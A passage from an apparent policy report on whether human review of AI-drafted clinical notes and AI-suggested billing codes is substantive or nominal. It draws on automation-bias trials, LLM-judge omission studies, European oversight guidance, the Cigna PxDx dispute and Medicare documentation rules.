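*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 15 participants from Norway and Sweden each coded 20 notes, half of them with a tool that suggested five to seven codes per note. On longer notes, the tool cut the median coding time by 46%, and accuracy was 67% with the tool and 62% without it. On shorter notes, accuracy was 70% with the tool and 60% without it. In a trial this small, accuracy differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The reference answers came mainly from one senior coder, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

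Final accuracy alone is not enough to calculate the catch rate. If a tool's top suggestion is right 67% of the time, a coder who always accepts it without reading the note will score 67%. A careful coder who corrects much of a worse tool's output could get the same score. To measure the catch rate, researchers would have to look only at the cases the tool got wrong and count how often the coder corrected them. Chomutare and colleagues logged every suggestion and whether the coder accepted, modified or ignored it. That count might be possible from their logs, but the published results cover only time, accuracy and user ratings.

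*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, which followed ten certified coders in a working hospital in Taiwan for 13 weeks and 10,688 discharge summaries. The coders worked faster with AI, and Dai and colleagues report that accuracy held steady. By the last month, the coders were using AI for 91% of their summaries. On the trial's records, roughly one in five of the codes proposed by the best model did not match the reference codes. But the trial's research questions concerned coding time and the coders' satisfaction, not how many of the wrong proposals they rejected.

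Some tools try to make checking easier by showing the passage that supports each code. *MKE-Coder* (2025) tested one on 100 Chinese medical records and compared coders' accuracy with and without suggestions. Coders also rated the evidence, and the top rating, "fully supported", meant that they could trust the code without reading the rest of the record. Skipping the rest saves time, but the coder can't then find a contradiction elsewhere in the record. For example, Ms Cole's blood result from her earlier admission would have looked like convincing evidence for her false anaemia code.

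### The pull of a suggested answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

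Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but very experienced radiologists still misrated more than half of those mammograms.

Other experiments have found smaller effects, partly because they count errors more narrowly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first on their own and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if the expert had been right alone and then switched to a wrong answer because of bad AI advice. This happened about 7% of the time, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The AI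 still made the experts more accurate overall, so a reviewer can do better on average with AI and also make some errors they would not have made without it.

Researchers can put a number on the pull of advice by comparing a person's first answer with their final one:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's cancer risk at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 20% and settles on 15%. The doctor has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while GPs in a study of AI-assisted cancer risk assessment averaged about 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, the AI estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as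 the expert's first estimate did.

All of this assumes that the reviewer gives an answer before seeing the AI's. Dr Osei didn't write a note on Mr Hale before reading the scribe's version, so only memory of the visit could have led Osei to question "heart failure, stable".

### Errors that rarely occur

In a passage quoted by Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues offer one explanation for their result. They argue that complacency increases as a tool becomes more reliable, and that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

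Their experiment did not test whether the frequency of errors affects the share that reviewers miss. More than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, so errors were not rare, and every physician saw the same mixture. The mammogram study, with its run of ten correct suggestions, has the same limitation because no group started with a less reliable system. A proper test would show reviewers the same errors at different frequencies, but there seems to be none for clinical notes or codes.

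The question matters because scribes are improving. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new version cuts errors from 30 to 10 per hundred notes, and that doctors, reviewing less carefully, catch 20% of them instead of 50%. Errors in the drafts fall by two-thirds, but errors in the signed notes fall by only about half, from 15 to 8. The catch rate might not fall at all, but a clinic that assumes it stays constant could overestimate the benefit of a better product.

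### Noticing what isn't there

A reviewer can find an invented statement by reading the note and asking whether each sentence is true, but that method doesn't work for omissions. To catch the omission, Osei would have had to remember listening to Hale's lungs and notice that the draft didn't mention it. O'Kane and colleagues, discussing simulation studies of AI notes, also say that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent.

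AI checkers may have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) uses the term "omission blindness" for this weakness in AI systems that check AI-written notes against a transcript. One prompt it reproduces tells the AI judge to consider each part of the note worded differently from the transcript, and to pass the note if none of those differences would mislead a clinician. A judge that follows this procedure will never get to a symptom that appears only in the transcript. A doctor who reads a draft from top to bottom works in much the same way.

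There is little direct evidence on how many omissions human reviewers miss. One error in the portal study was arguably an omission, since the draft about the child with ketoacidosis gave generic advice on stomach viruses and left out the emergency. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged it, but they missed other errors in that study almost as often.

The dictation study gives mixed support. Between the transcriptionist's version and the signed note, missing words fell by 24% and errors caused by unclear pronunciation fell by 41%, as one would expect if odd-looking words are easier to spot than absent ones. But added words fell by only 18%, so the doctors were no better at removing added words than at restoring missing ones. These figures include trivial errors, and a word dropped from a dictated sentence isn't the same as a whole topic that a scribe has left out.

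### Text that reads well

AI scribes write clear, confident sentences whether or not the content is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that this language conveys more certainty than the output deserves, but notes that the studies it identified had not tested this directly. Drawing on psychology, Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) argue in *From authoring to editing* that writing a note takes effort because the doctor has to select and weigh the facts, while reading a polished note invites quick acceptance.

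The argument is reasonable, but reviewers also miss obvious errors in text that isn't fluent. In the dictation study, transcriptionists marked words they couldn't make out with a blank between question marks, which the doctor was supposed to fill in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still contained such a mark, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Some of those doctors probably signed without reading, and Zhou and colleagues question whether physicians have enough time to review their notes even superficially. An experiment that put the same error into a polished draft and a rough one could show how much fluency contributes to missed errors.

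### The hours between the visit and the signature

Unless the clinic keeps a recording or transcript, the doctor has to check the draft against memory, and doctors often sign late. In the dictation study, doctors took a median of more than 23 hours to sign a note after it was returned to them, and an average of four and a half days. One note waited 146 days. The doctor may have seen dozens of other patients in between. Zhou and colleagues did not report whether more errors remained in the notes that waited longest.

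The "generation effect", which Raka and colleagues point to, is another reason to expect memory to be a problem with scribes. Learning research has found that people retain information better when they produce it themselves than when they only review it. Doctors who use a scribe don't rehearse the visit by typing a note soon afterwards, so they may remember less when they check the draft. This extension of the finding is plausible, but there is still no evidence that doctors catch fewer errors at the end of the day than straight after a visit.

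### Time pressure

The pathology experiment is the most direct test of time pressure. The experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. The limit did not make them adopt wrong advice more often, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected that it might. But when they did adopt wrong advice, their estimates were further from the truth than without the limit. They also relied more on the AI in general when time was short. Some earlier studies found more dependence on automation under time pressure, and others found less.

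A tumour-cell estimate can be slightly or very wrong, but a coder either accepts or rejects a heart failure code, so it is unclear what "more severe" automation bias would mean in coding. Extra reliance on the AI could lead coders to accept more wrong codes, but the experiment can't confirm that.

Doctors have little time to spare for review. O´Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. About two-thirds of the scribe users in the British survey see 26 or more patients a day, and editing 26 notes at that pace would take almost two hours. Raka and colleagues cite an evaluation of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health centres, in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the records system per eight hours of scheduled time. If doctors who now skim their drafts took 4.5 minutes to edit each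 one, much or all of that saving could disappear. Hospitals that bought a scribe to save time therefore have a reason not to look too closely at how long doctors spend on review.

### Doctors in training

Resident physicians, qualified doctors training in a specialty, saved far more time in the same evaluation, at 94 minutes per eight hours. Training hospitals therefore have a strong incentive to give them scribes. But according to Raka and colleagues, as of October 2026 no study had measured whether trainees catch the errors in the notes they sign, or whether those signed notes are accurate.

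Raka and colleagues see the same gap in research on scribes generally. Human review protects the record only if the reviewer is competent and the review actually happens, and they argue that the published evidence addresses neither condition. Evaluations have focused on time and workload. The portal study comes closest to an exception because it measured what practising physicians did with known errors, but it used a different kind of document.

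Trainees are a particular worry because they are still learning what a correct note should contain. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that trainees would be more vulnerable to it. The least experienced radiologists lost the most accuracy when the suggestion was wrong, and the less experienced pathology experts relied more on the AI.

Medical schools have been slow to add AI to their curricula. Raka and colleagues searched the public materials of the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. As of May 2026, two had made AI part of the core curriculum and two had active pilots. None of the curricula they identified explicitly covered ambient scribes.

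One proposal is to teach review as a skill, using simulated visits and AI notes with planted errors. Trainees would correct the notes, rate how thoroughly they thought they had caught the errors, and then compare that rating with how many they had found. A pathology experiment suggests why the comparison could be useful. Experts who were confident in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more.

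## What makes a review substantive rather than nominal?

A review is substantive if a competent person checks the output and has the source, the time and the authority to change or reject it. It is nominal if the person who signs off did not, or could not, check the output against its source. The same review can be substantive on one question and nominal on another. For example, the clinic's coder properly checked whether the note supported a level 4 visit, but did not give a second opinion on whether Mr Hale had heart failure.

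The seven tests below are a synthesis, and no regulator or court has adopted them as a list. The first five come mainly from European guidance on human involvement in automated decisions. The last two address problems specific to billing.

| Test | Applied to a note | Applied to a code |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | The clinician can look up what was said, or reviews the draft while the visit is fresh | The coder can open the whole record and ask the clinician about anything doubtful |
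| Competence | The reviewer can judge the medicine and knows the scribe's usual mistakes | The reviewer knows the coding rules and the tool's usual mistakes |
| Enough time | There is time to read the whole note and look up doubtful statements | There is time to find the support for each code |
| Authority to reject | The clinician can discard the draft and write a new note | The coder can refuse a code without a penalty for slowing down the billing |
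| Independent judgement | The clinician settles on the main findings and diagnoses before reading the draft | The coder chooses a visit level or main diagnosis before seeing the tool's choice |
| Readiness to remove | The clinician deletes unsupported diagnoses as well as filling gaps | The coder deletes and downgrades codes as well as adding them |
| Corrections that reach the claim | A change to the note triggers a new check of the codes | A rejected code comes off the claim, even if the claim has already gone out |

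### European definitions of meaningful involvement

European data-protection law restricts some decisions that computers make alone, so it has had to define human involvement. In the United Kingdom, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, explains that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should have the authority to change the decision, have enough training to understand the system's limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The review must also come early enough to change the outcome. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year.

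The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes between "meaningful" and "effective" oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as meaningful if the person is actively involved and in a position to improve the decisions, and effective if the involvement has a tangible good result. The seven tests mostly concern the conditions for meaningful review rather than its results, so a clinic could pass all seven and still have a poor catch rate.

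The Dutch data-protection authority's final guidance of July 2025 requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). A coder who followed that principle would check information outside the note the tool had read, such as the dates of Ms Cole's blood results.

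Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article sets no minimum review time. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law forum, warns that people can easily become rubber stampers even where the law requires oversight, particularly when the system is complex or highly specialised.

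None of these texts governs how an American clinic bills Medicare, and they mostly address other decisions, such as those on credit, jobs or benefits. They are still useful here because they describe what a reviewer needs, which the American rules on signatures do not. The law firm DLA Piper draws nearly the same list from the European material: "authority, competence, independence, time and information".

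Of these, authority is the easiest to grant on paper and withhold in practice. EDPS notes that reviewers may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. According to Fox Rothschild (2025), it advises that reviewers should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. A coder with full authority to reject a code may still rarely do so if accepting takes one click, rejecting requires a written explanation, and the manager counts charts per hour.

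To put the principles into practice, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests giving reviewers a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and the right to halt the whole system without reprisal. Dr Osei, who skimmed the draft between patients, had none of these protections.

### Removing codes and correcting claims

A review that only adds codes can make a hospital's bills less accurate even if every added code is right. Suppose software searches 1,000 charts and finds 40 diagnoses that doctors treated but nobody coded. The same charts also contain 40 coded diagnoses that the records don't support, but the software doesn't look for those. If each diagnosis adds $500 to Medicare's payment, the hospital was underpaid $20,000 for the missing codes and overpaid $20,000 for the unsupported ones, so the errors cancelled out.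 After coders accept the 40 additions, Medicare has overpaid by $20,000.

How readily coders remove unsupported codes depends partly on whether the hospital sets up the work so that they see those codes. Someone has to search for unsupported codes as actively as for missing ones. EDPS similarly recommends that audit samples should contain both positive and negative outcomes.

The last test covers what happens after the reviewer finds an error. Suppose Osei had reread Hale's note the next morning and deleted heart failure from it. If the coding tool had already processed the earlier version, the heart failure code could have stayed on the claim. The claim would then have been wrong, and the clinic's own corrected note would have contradicted it.

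The ICO says that human involvement must come before the organisation applies the decision to a person. For a clinical claim, the equivalent moment is the release of the bill, so it is safest to hold the claim until the clinician has signed and to rerun the coding after any later change. The clinic also has to correct the diagnosis wherever else the software copied it. If heart failure stays on Hale's list of current conditions, the scribe may add it to the draft note for his next visit.

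### Cigna's PxDx system

The clearest public allegation of nominal review concerns an insurer, not a provider. The doctors were signing refusals to pay, so any errors saved the insurer money instead of bringing extra money to a clinic. But they allegedly signed off on the computer's output without reviewing it, as a clinician does when signing an unread note.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would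 have taken about 40 hours.

Former Cigna employees said the company's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared cases.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, who appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test itself had confirmed one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This single case is weak evidence about the other denials, but here the record contained the information needed to decide the claim correctly.

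Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". Cigna later said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and matches codes without using algorithms or AI. Cigna also said that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* describes this as an individual review by a physician, who receives no more than 50 claims at a time. The former doctor also spoke of 50 at a time, so the two accounts may agree on batch size and differ on what the doctors did with the claims.

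Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little to that dispute. Cigna's better argument is that Medicare also rejects claims automatically when the diagnosis doesn't fit the procedure. Comparing two codes doesn't require a doctor. But Cigna's plans, as the court read them, promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, so Cigna had to have one make that decision.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that Cigna had argued its doctors met the plan's requirement because they controlled the system. Drozd refused to read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

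The ruling was a partial win for the patients. Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had offered evidence that the system had not denied their claims and they had offered none in reply. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally takes the plaintiffs' account as true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna (2025) denied the allegations in its formal answer that May.

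By August 2026, no court had decided whether the doctors' reviews were real, and two named plaintiffs remained. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and some of its witnesses had testified under oath for both this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The parties asked the court to schedule arguments from October 2026 to March 2027 on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

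### What reading time can show

The 1.2-second figure is so damaging because nobody can read a patient's file in that time. The same reasoning works for a clinical note. At 240 words a minute, a typical reading speed for adults, a 600-word note takes 2.5 minutes:

600 words ÷ 240 words per minute = 2.5 minutes

A clinician who opens a 600-word draft note for the first time and signs it 15 seconds later has almost certainly not read it. At 240 words per minute, a reader covers about 60 words in that time, or a tenth of the note.

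Checking a note against its source takes much longer than reading the note. A 15-minute conversation at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 2,250 words, which alone would take more than nine minutes to read. Few clinics could spare the time for that at every visit. A clinician who remembers the visit well doesn't need the whole transcript, but does need a quick way to look up a doubtful sentence.

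A short review time is weak evidence of nominal review on its own. The clinician may have corrected the draft during the visit and reopened it only to sign, or may have read it on a phone whose activity the clinic's system doesn't track. A fair auditor would ask about both possibilities before concluding that nobody had read the note.

A long review time is even weaker evidence. The clinician may have opened the note and then answered the phone, and slow readers also miss errors. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), radiologists spent an average of 109 seconds on each report in an error-finding test, and those in training found only about half of the planted errors. If a clinic required a minimum review time, notes would probably stay open longer, but clinicians might not read them more carefully.

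### Review designs for people

Some scribes link each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. If Osei's had done so, clicking on "heart failure, stable" would have brought up the words "if the swelling comes back", and the mistake would have been obvious in seconds. These links make the source quick to check, and they should work best against inventions and overstated certainty. They don't help catch omissions, since a missing lung examination has no sentence to click on. There seems to be no published figure for how many more errors reviewers catch with such links.

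Coding tools that link each code to a supporting passage would be safer if they also showed recent results or statements that conflict with the code, because the coder may not read the rest of the record.

Another design has the coder choose a code before seeing the AI's suggestion. If the coder picks level 3 and the tool then suggests level 4, the claim gets a closer look. Without the coder's first answer, that disagreement would go unnoticed. The evidence for this design is indirect. The pathology experts described earlier gave their own answers first and still sometimes followed bad advice, so answering first doesn't eliminate automation bias. That experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether answering first reduces the bias.

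This method makes the coder do the work twice, so most organisations could use it only for selected claims or as an occasional exercise. The EDPS recommends the latter, testing reviewers periodically without the system's help, which would also show whether they can still work alone.

A checklist takes fewer resources and replaces the vague question "Is this note right?" with specific ones based on the errors that AI scribes make. Did the clinician make this diagnosis today? Did the clinic perform this test, or only plan it? Who reported this symptom? Asking the first question alone might have caught the heart failure error in Hale's case. A checklist can also list what the note should contain, such as the examination and the patient's allergies, so the reviewer doesn't have to notice omissions unprompted. Direct evidence that checklists help people review AI-written notes is lacking, and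 a busy clinician can tick boxes as automatically as they can sign a note.

The evidence for using a second reader is stronger. If two reviewers each catch half the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, they catch 75% together, because the second finds half of what the first missed. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, the transcriptionist and the doctor together removed 447 of 468 significant errors, or about 96%. They drew on different sources, since the transcriptionist worked from the recording and the doctor knew the patient.

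A second reader adds less when both readers rely on the same evidence. A second coder with Hale's note would have accepted the same codes as the first. Second readers may also take less care if they know that someone has already checked the work. EDPS reserves independent double review for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, and calls for a documented way to resolve disagreements. In billing, the most likely candidates for double review are codes that change the payment for a whole hospital stay or a year of Medicare Advantage membership.

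### AI that checks AI

Software can be the second reader at a much lower cost, but language models that check a note against its transcript (LLM judges) tend to miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026) measured this weakness.

The researchers tested the judges on 495 pairs of notes that differed only by one planted error. The error was an added or altered fact in 202 pairs and a missing fact in 293. A good judge should give the faulty note the lower score, and a judge that guessed would do so half the time. Across eight designs, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the instructions did not produce a usable detector.

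The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. A version with separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. A version that did everything in one request flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note.

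Suppose a clinic runs 1,000 notes through each version, and 150 of them have an omission. The first version would flag about 37 faulty notes and 23 good ones. The second would flag about 55 faulty notes and 53 good ones. Either would be useful as an extra check, but the first would miss about 113 faulty notes and the second about 95. Both versions also failed when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the assessment mentioned. A clinic would have to adjust the tool on its own notes because the settings that worked on the test pairs did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes.

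The method gives some indirect support for checklists, since giving the models a list of specific facts helped them more than asking them generally to look for gaps. But the portal-message study suggests that people may not have the same weakness.

Shen and colleagues' radiology study seems at first to contradict the finding about omissions. They planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 Chinese emergency reports and gave all 100 to the model DeepSeek-R1 and to 12 radiologists. The model found 84.4% of the errors after seeing six example reports and 60.9% without them. Senior and attending radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%, which was not significantly different from the model's result. The model also found every critical omission, while the trainees found half of them or fewer.

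"Omission" meant different things in the two studies. A radiology report has a findings section and a conclusion, and a typical omission was a lesion that appeared in the findings but not in the conclusion. The model was given both sections, so it could detect the mismatch. It was not given the scans, so if the radiologist had overlooked a fracture and left it out of both sections, the model could not have detected the omission.

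The radiology study also tested the model on 800 real reports. Senior radiologists confirmed 117 of its flags (56.5%) as true errors, so about 90 were false alarms. That ratio is tolerable for a proofreader, but it doesn't show how many errors the model missed. The 84.4% from the test with planted errors may not hold in daily use, because those errors were much more frequent than a hospital would normally see.

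AI checkers also do better with local context. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had an AI checker review drafted replies to patients, with and without up to five similar messages that the hospital's clinicians had already answered. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and marked 102 specific errors. The checker found 30 of these errors without the earlier replies and 59 with them, while its false alarms fell from 102 to 75. These counts depend on one physician's judgment, and another might have marked different errors. A billing checker could use past claims in the same way, but it would then learn any habitual errors in the clinic's coding.

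All of these figures describe the software alone. None of the three studies measured whether human reviewers correct more errors with the checker than without it, which is what the claim depends on. Reviewers may ignore flags if nearly half are false. They may also read an unflagged note less carefully, which would be a mistake when the checker misses most omissions.

### Lighter review for some claims

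Clinicians and billing managers can reasonably object that full review would use up the time the software saves. A doctor would need 65 minutes just to read 26 notes of 600 words each. A hospital whose coders checked every proposed code against the entire record would pay for the software and still need nearly as many coders as before.

According to EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be used until its makers have fixed it. Such a system is a poor product, and no arrangement of reviewers will make it good value for a clinic. For a tool that is usually right, the practical approach is to sort claims by risk and focus review where an error is most likely or would matter most. Under both EDPS and Article 14, oversight should be proportionate to risk.

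The best candidates for lighter review are codes supported by a reliable record that the scribe did not write. A vaccination is a good example if the clinic scanned the vial and a nurse recorded the dose. So is a laboratory test with an order and a result in the system. A level 3 visit for one long-standing condition, with a matching prescription, could also qualify if past checks found few errors in such claims.

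Other claims need full review, including those with a chronic disease new to the patient's record, a secondary diagnosis that moves a hospital stay into a higher-paying group, or a diagnosis the doctor added after a software prompt. So do claims with a diagnosis based on one laboratory value, or with a physical examination recorded in the note for a telephone visit.

The sorting rule can determine whether a person closely reviews a faulty claim. The error in Hale's claim was worth about $40, so a clinic that sorted by money alone would have put the claim in the light group. Sorting by the coding tool's confidence would probably have done the same, because the note stated the diagnosis plainly. A rule that looked for new chronic diagnoses without a drug, test or referral would have sent the claim to a person, who could have asked Osei about it.

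Suppose a clinic codes 100 claims a day, and a full review takes six minutes while a light one takes one minute. Giving every claim a full review would take ten hours, while giving 20 a full review and 80 a light one would take three hours and 20 minutes. If the clinic then picks eight of the 80 at random and gives them a full review instead of a light one, the total rises to four hours. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a clinic can keep checking its light group and still save more than half of the review time.

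The random sample justifies the light reviews. Without it, the clinic is assuming that claims are safe because the sorting rule assigned them to light review. Reviewers have to check the sample against the original source, since comparing it with the note would miss errors like Hale's. If they find that one kind of claim often contains errors, it should move to full review even if the amounts are small, because software can repeat the same error in every similar visit. The clinic should also check again after each software update, as EDPS advises, since the earlier results apply to the old version.

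Under the ICO's draft guidance, spot checks are not enough for meaningful human involvement because some decisions are never checked. By that standard, if software releases a claim without a check, that claim remains an automated decision, however carefully a person examines others. An American clinic may use sampling where the payer's rules allow it, but it should not tell the payer that a person reviewed every claim.

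Sorting claims by risk applies only to billing review. A clinician still has to read the whole note even when the claim is low-risk, because an aspirin allergy recorded in error can harm the patient without changing the bill.

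## Which rules require human review, and what do they ask for?

American rules on AI-written records mostly require a clinician's signature, and only a few mention review. Their legal force varies. A doctor can be fined for breaking a state law, while failing to meet a condition of payment may not break any law but still allows Medicare to refuse the bill. Agencies also publish voluntary guidance about conduct they find suspicious, and professional bodies write standards that many hospitals adopt as policy.

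### Medicare's signature rules

Claims reviewers look for signed and dated documentation from the people responsible for the care, and CMS may deny a claim without it, according to *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (CMS, 2024). CMS defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Read literally, the "or" means a doctor can sign to accept a note without knowing whether it is correct.

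CMS requires a doctor only to sign an entry written by a human scribe, but a doctor who relies on a medical student's note of a visit "must review and verify" it. CMS explains those words in brackets as "sign and date", so an auditor sees the same act in both cases.

The July 2025 revision treats AI as a kind of scribe. LeadingAge reports that it groups AI with dictation software, as something that transcribes a record for a clinician to authenticate. That description fits speech recognition better than an ambient scribe. CGS Medicare (2012, updated 2017), a Medicare contractor, expects a human scribe to write what the physician dictates. Dr Osei dictated nothing, but the software selected which parts of the conversation to keep and turned a conditional remark into a diagnosis, which is closer to what a student does when writing up a visit. Under the student rule, Osei would have had an explicit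 duty to review the draft, though a signature and date would still have been enough to document that review.

The same CGS guidance once let a physician count a nurse's or technician's update to the patient's history towards the level of the visit only if the physician had reviewed and addressed the update. History no longer sets the level of an office visit, so the rule has lost most of its effect there. But the rule still shows that a Medicare contractor can make payment depend on whether the physician reviewed someone else's entry.

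Medicare's rules on corrections are more exact. Noridian's *Medical Documentation Signature Requirements* requires electronic records to identify every amendment and show the original content, the new content, and the date and author of the change. CGS Medicare (2025) adds that amendments should be occasional, and that providers should not make them after a contractor has requested the records behind a claim, which is called an additional documentation request. Osei could have corrected Mr Hale's note the next morning but should not have done so after that request arrived. The clinic would still have had to return any overpayment.

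These rules produce useful evidence when a doctor changes a signed note, but they are much less useful for edits to an unsigned draft, where doctors make most of their corrections to AI notes. A doctor who reads the draft closely and finds nothing wrong leaves the same signature as one who never read it. If a note is missing its signature, its author can send CMS an attestation afterwards, and CMS may accept it regardless of its date. The attestation can establish who wrote the note, but it can't replace a check that should have happened months before.

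Hospitals have further duties under Medicare's conditions of participation, the rules they must meet to treat Medicare patients. Physicians Practice (2026) applies these rules to AI scribes, citing the requirement that medical records be completed promptly and properly. A note that leaves out an examination arguably fails that requirement. The conditions require a proper record but let the hospital decide how a clinician should check a draft.

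### Chart reviews that only add codes

HHS OIG published its *Medicare Advantage Industry Segment-Specific Compliance Program Guidance* on 3 February 2026, its first guidance for this part of Medicare since 1999. One of the most detailed sections covers risk adjustment. The new version covers doctors, medical groups and contractors as well as insurers, according to Sidley's *OIG Releases Long-Awaited Medicare Advantage Compliance Program Guidance* (2026).

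OIG calls the guidance voluntary, and Frier Levitt, a healthcare law firm, notes that OIG's use of "should" creates no new legal obligation. But much of the conduct OIG lists as potentially abusive could already be unlawful under the False Claims Act, and the government may cite the guidance to argue that a provider knew its conduct was improper.

One item on the list concerns chart reviews, in which a health plan or its contractor searches old medical records for unreported diagnoses. OIG objects to using these reviews to raise risk scores inappropriately, and to "failing to remove diagnosis codes previously submitted to CMS" when the same review shows that the record doesn't support them. Murphy calls this a one-way audit in *You need to have it both ways*.

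OIG had reason to single out this practice. In an earlier analysis, it found that 99% of chart reviews added diagnoses rather than deleting them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OIG: Billions in estimated Medicare Advantage payments 'raise concerns'*. Reviewers who looked equally hard for missing and unsupported diagnoses would be unlikely to make 99 additions for every deletion, although plans could argue, and may be partly right, that doctors leave out far more diagnoses than they invent.

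OIG recommends pairing any process that adds diagnoses with one that checks accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *OIG’s Managed Care Compliance Roadmap* (2026) describes the second process as an audit. OIG also suggests comparing doctors' coding rates to find outliers, and Sidley notes that plans could use AI for this. Sidley complains that OIG tells plans to scrutinise "high-risk" diagnosis codes without identifying them, even though years of audits would have let it do so.

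The plan, rather than the medical group, submits the data to CMS and must return the money, which creates a practical difficulty for the group. Frier Levitt advises a group that finds an unsupported code to tell the plan in time for it to correct the data, unless their contract sets out another procedure.

OIG's guidance does not define an adequate human review of an AI-suggested code. The law firm Frier Levitt recommends "human oversight in a meaningful capacity" and a record of which suggestions people accepted or rejected. This advice is sensible, but it does not come from OIG. The guidance doesn't cover Hale's visit, because he has traditional Medicare. OIG plans a separate document for hospitals, but Arnold & Porter reported in March 2026 that its release date was unknown.

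### Diagnoses with no visit behind them

For 2027, CMS proposed to stop paying plans for some of the diagnoses found in one-way chart reviews. It would leave diagnoses from "unlinked" chart review records, those that don't belong to a visit the plan has already reported to CMS, out of the risk scores that set a plan's payment. Frier Levitt reports a limited exception for members who switch plans. Murphy expected CMS to adopt the proposal.

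Suppose a plan's software searches a member's old records and finds "heart failure" in a scanned letter, but no visit on file with CMS supports the diagnosis. Under the proposal, the diagnosis would add nothing to the plan's payment, even if a certified coder carefully reviewed the letter and agreed with the software, because CMS would judge the diagnosis by its source.

The proposal also excludes diagnoses from audio-only visits. As described earlier, scribes have written up telephone consultations as if the clinician had physically examined the patient. A coder who relied on such a note could report the call as an in-person visit, and its diagnoses would then be wrongly counted.

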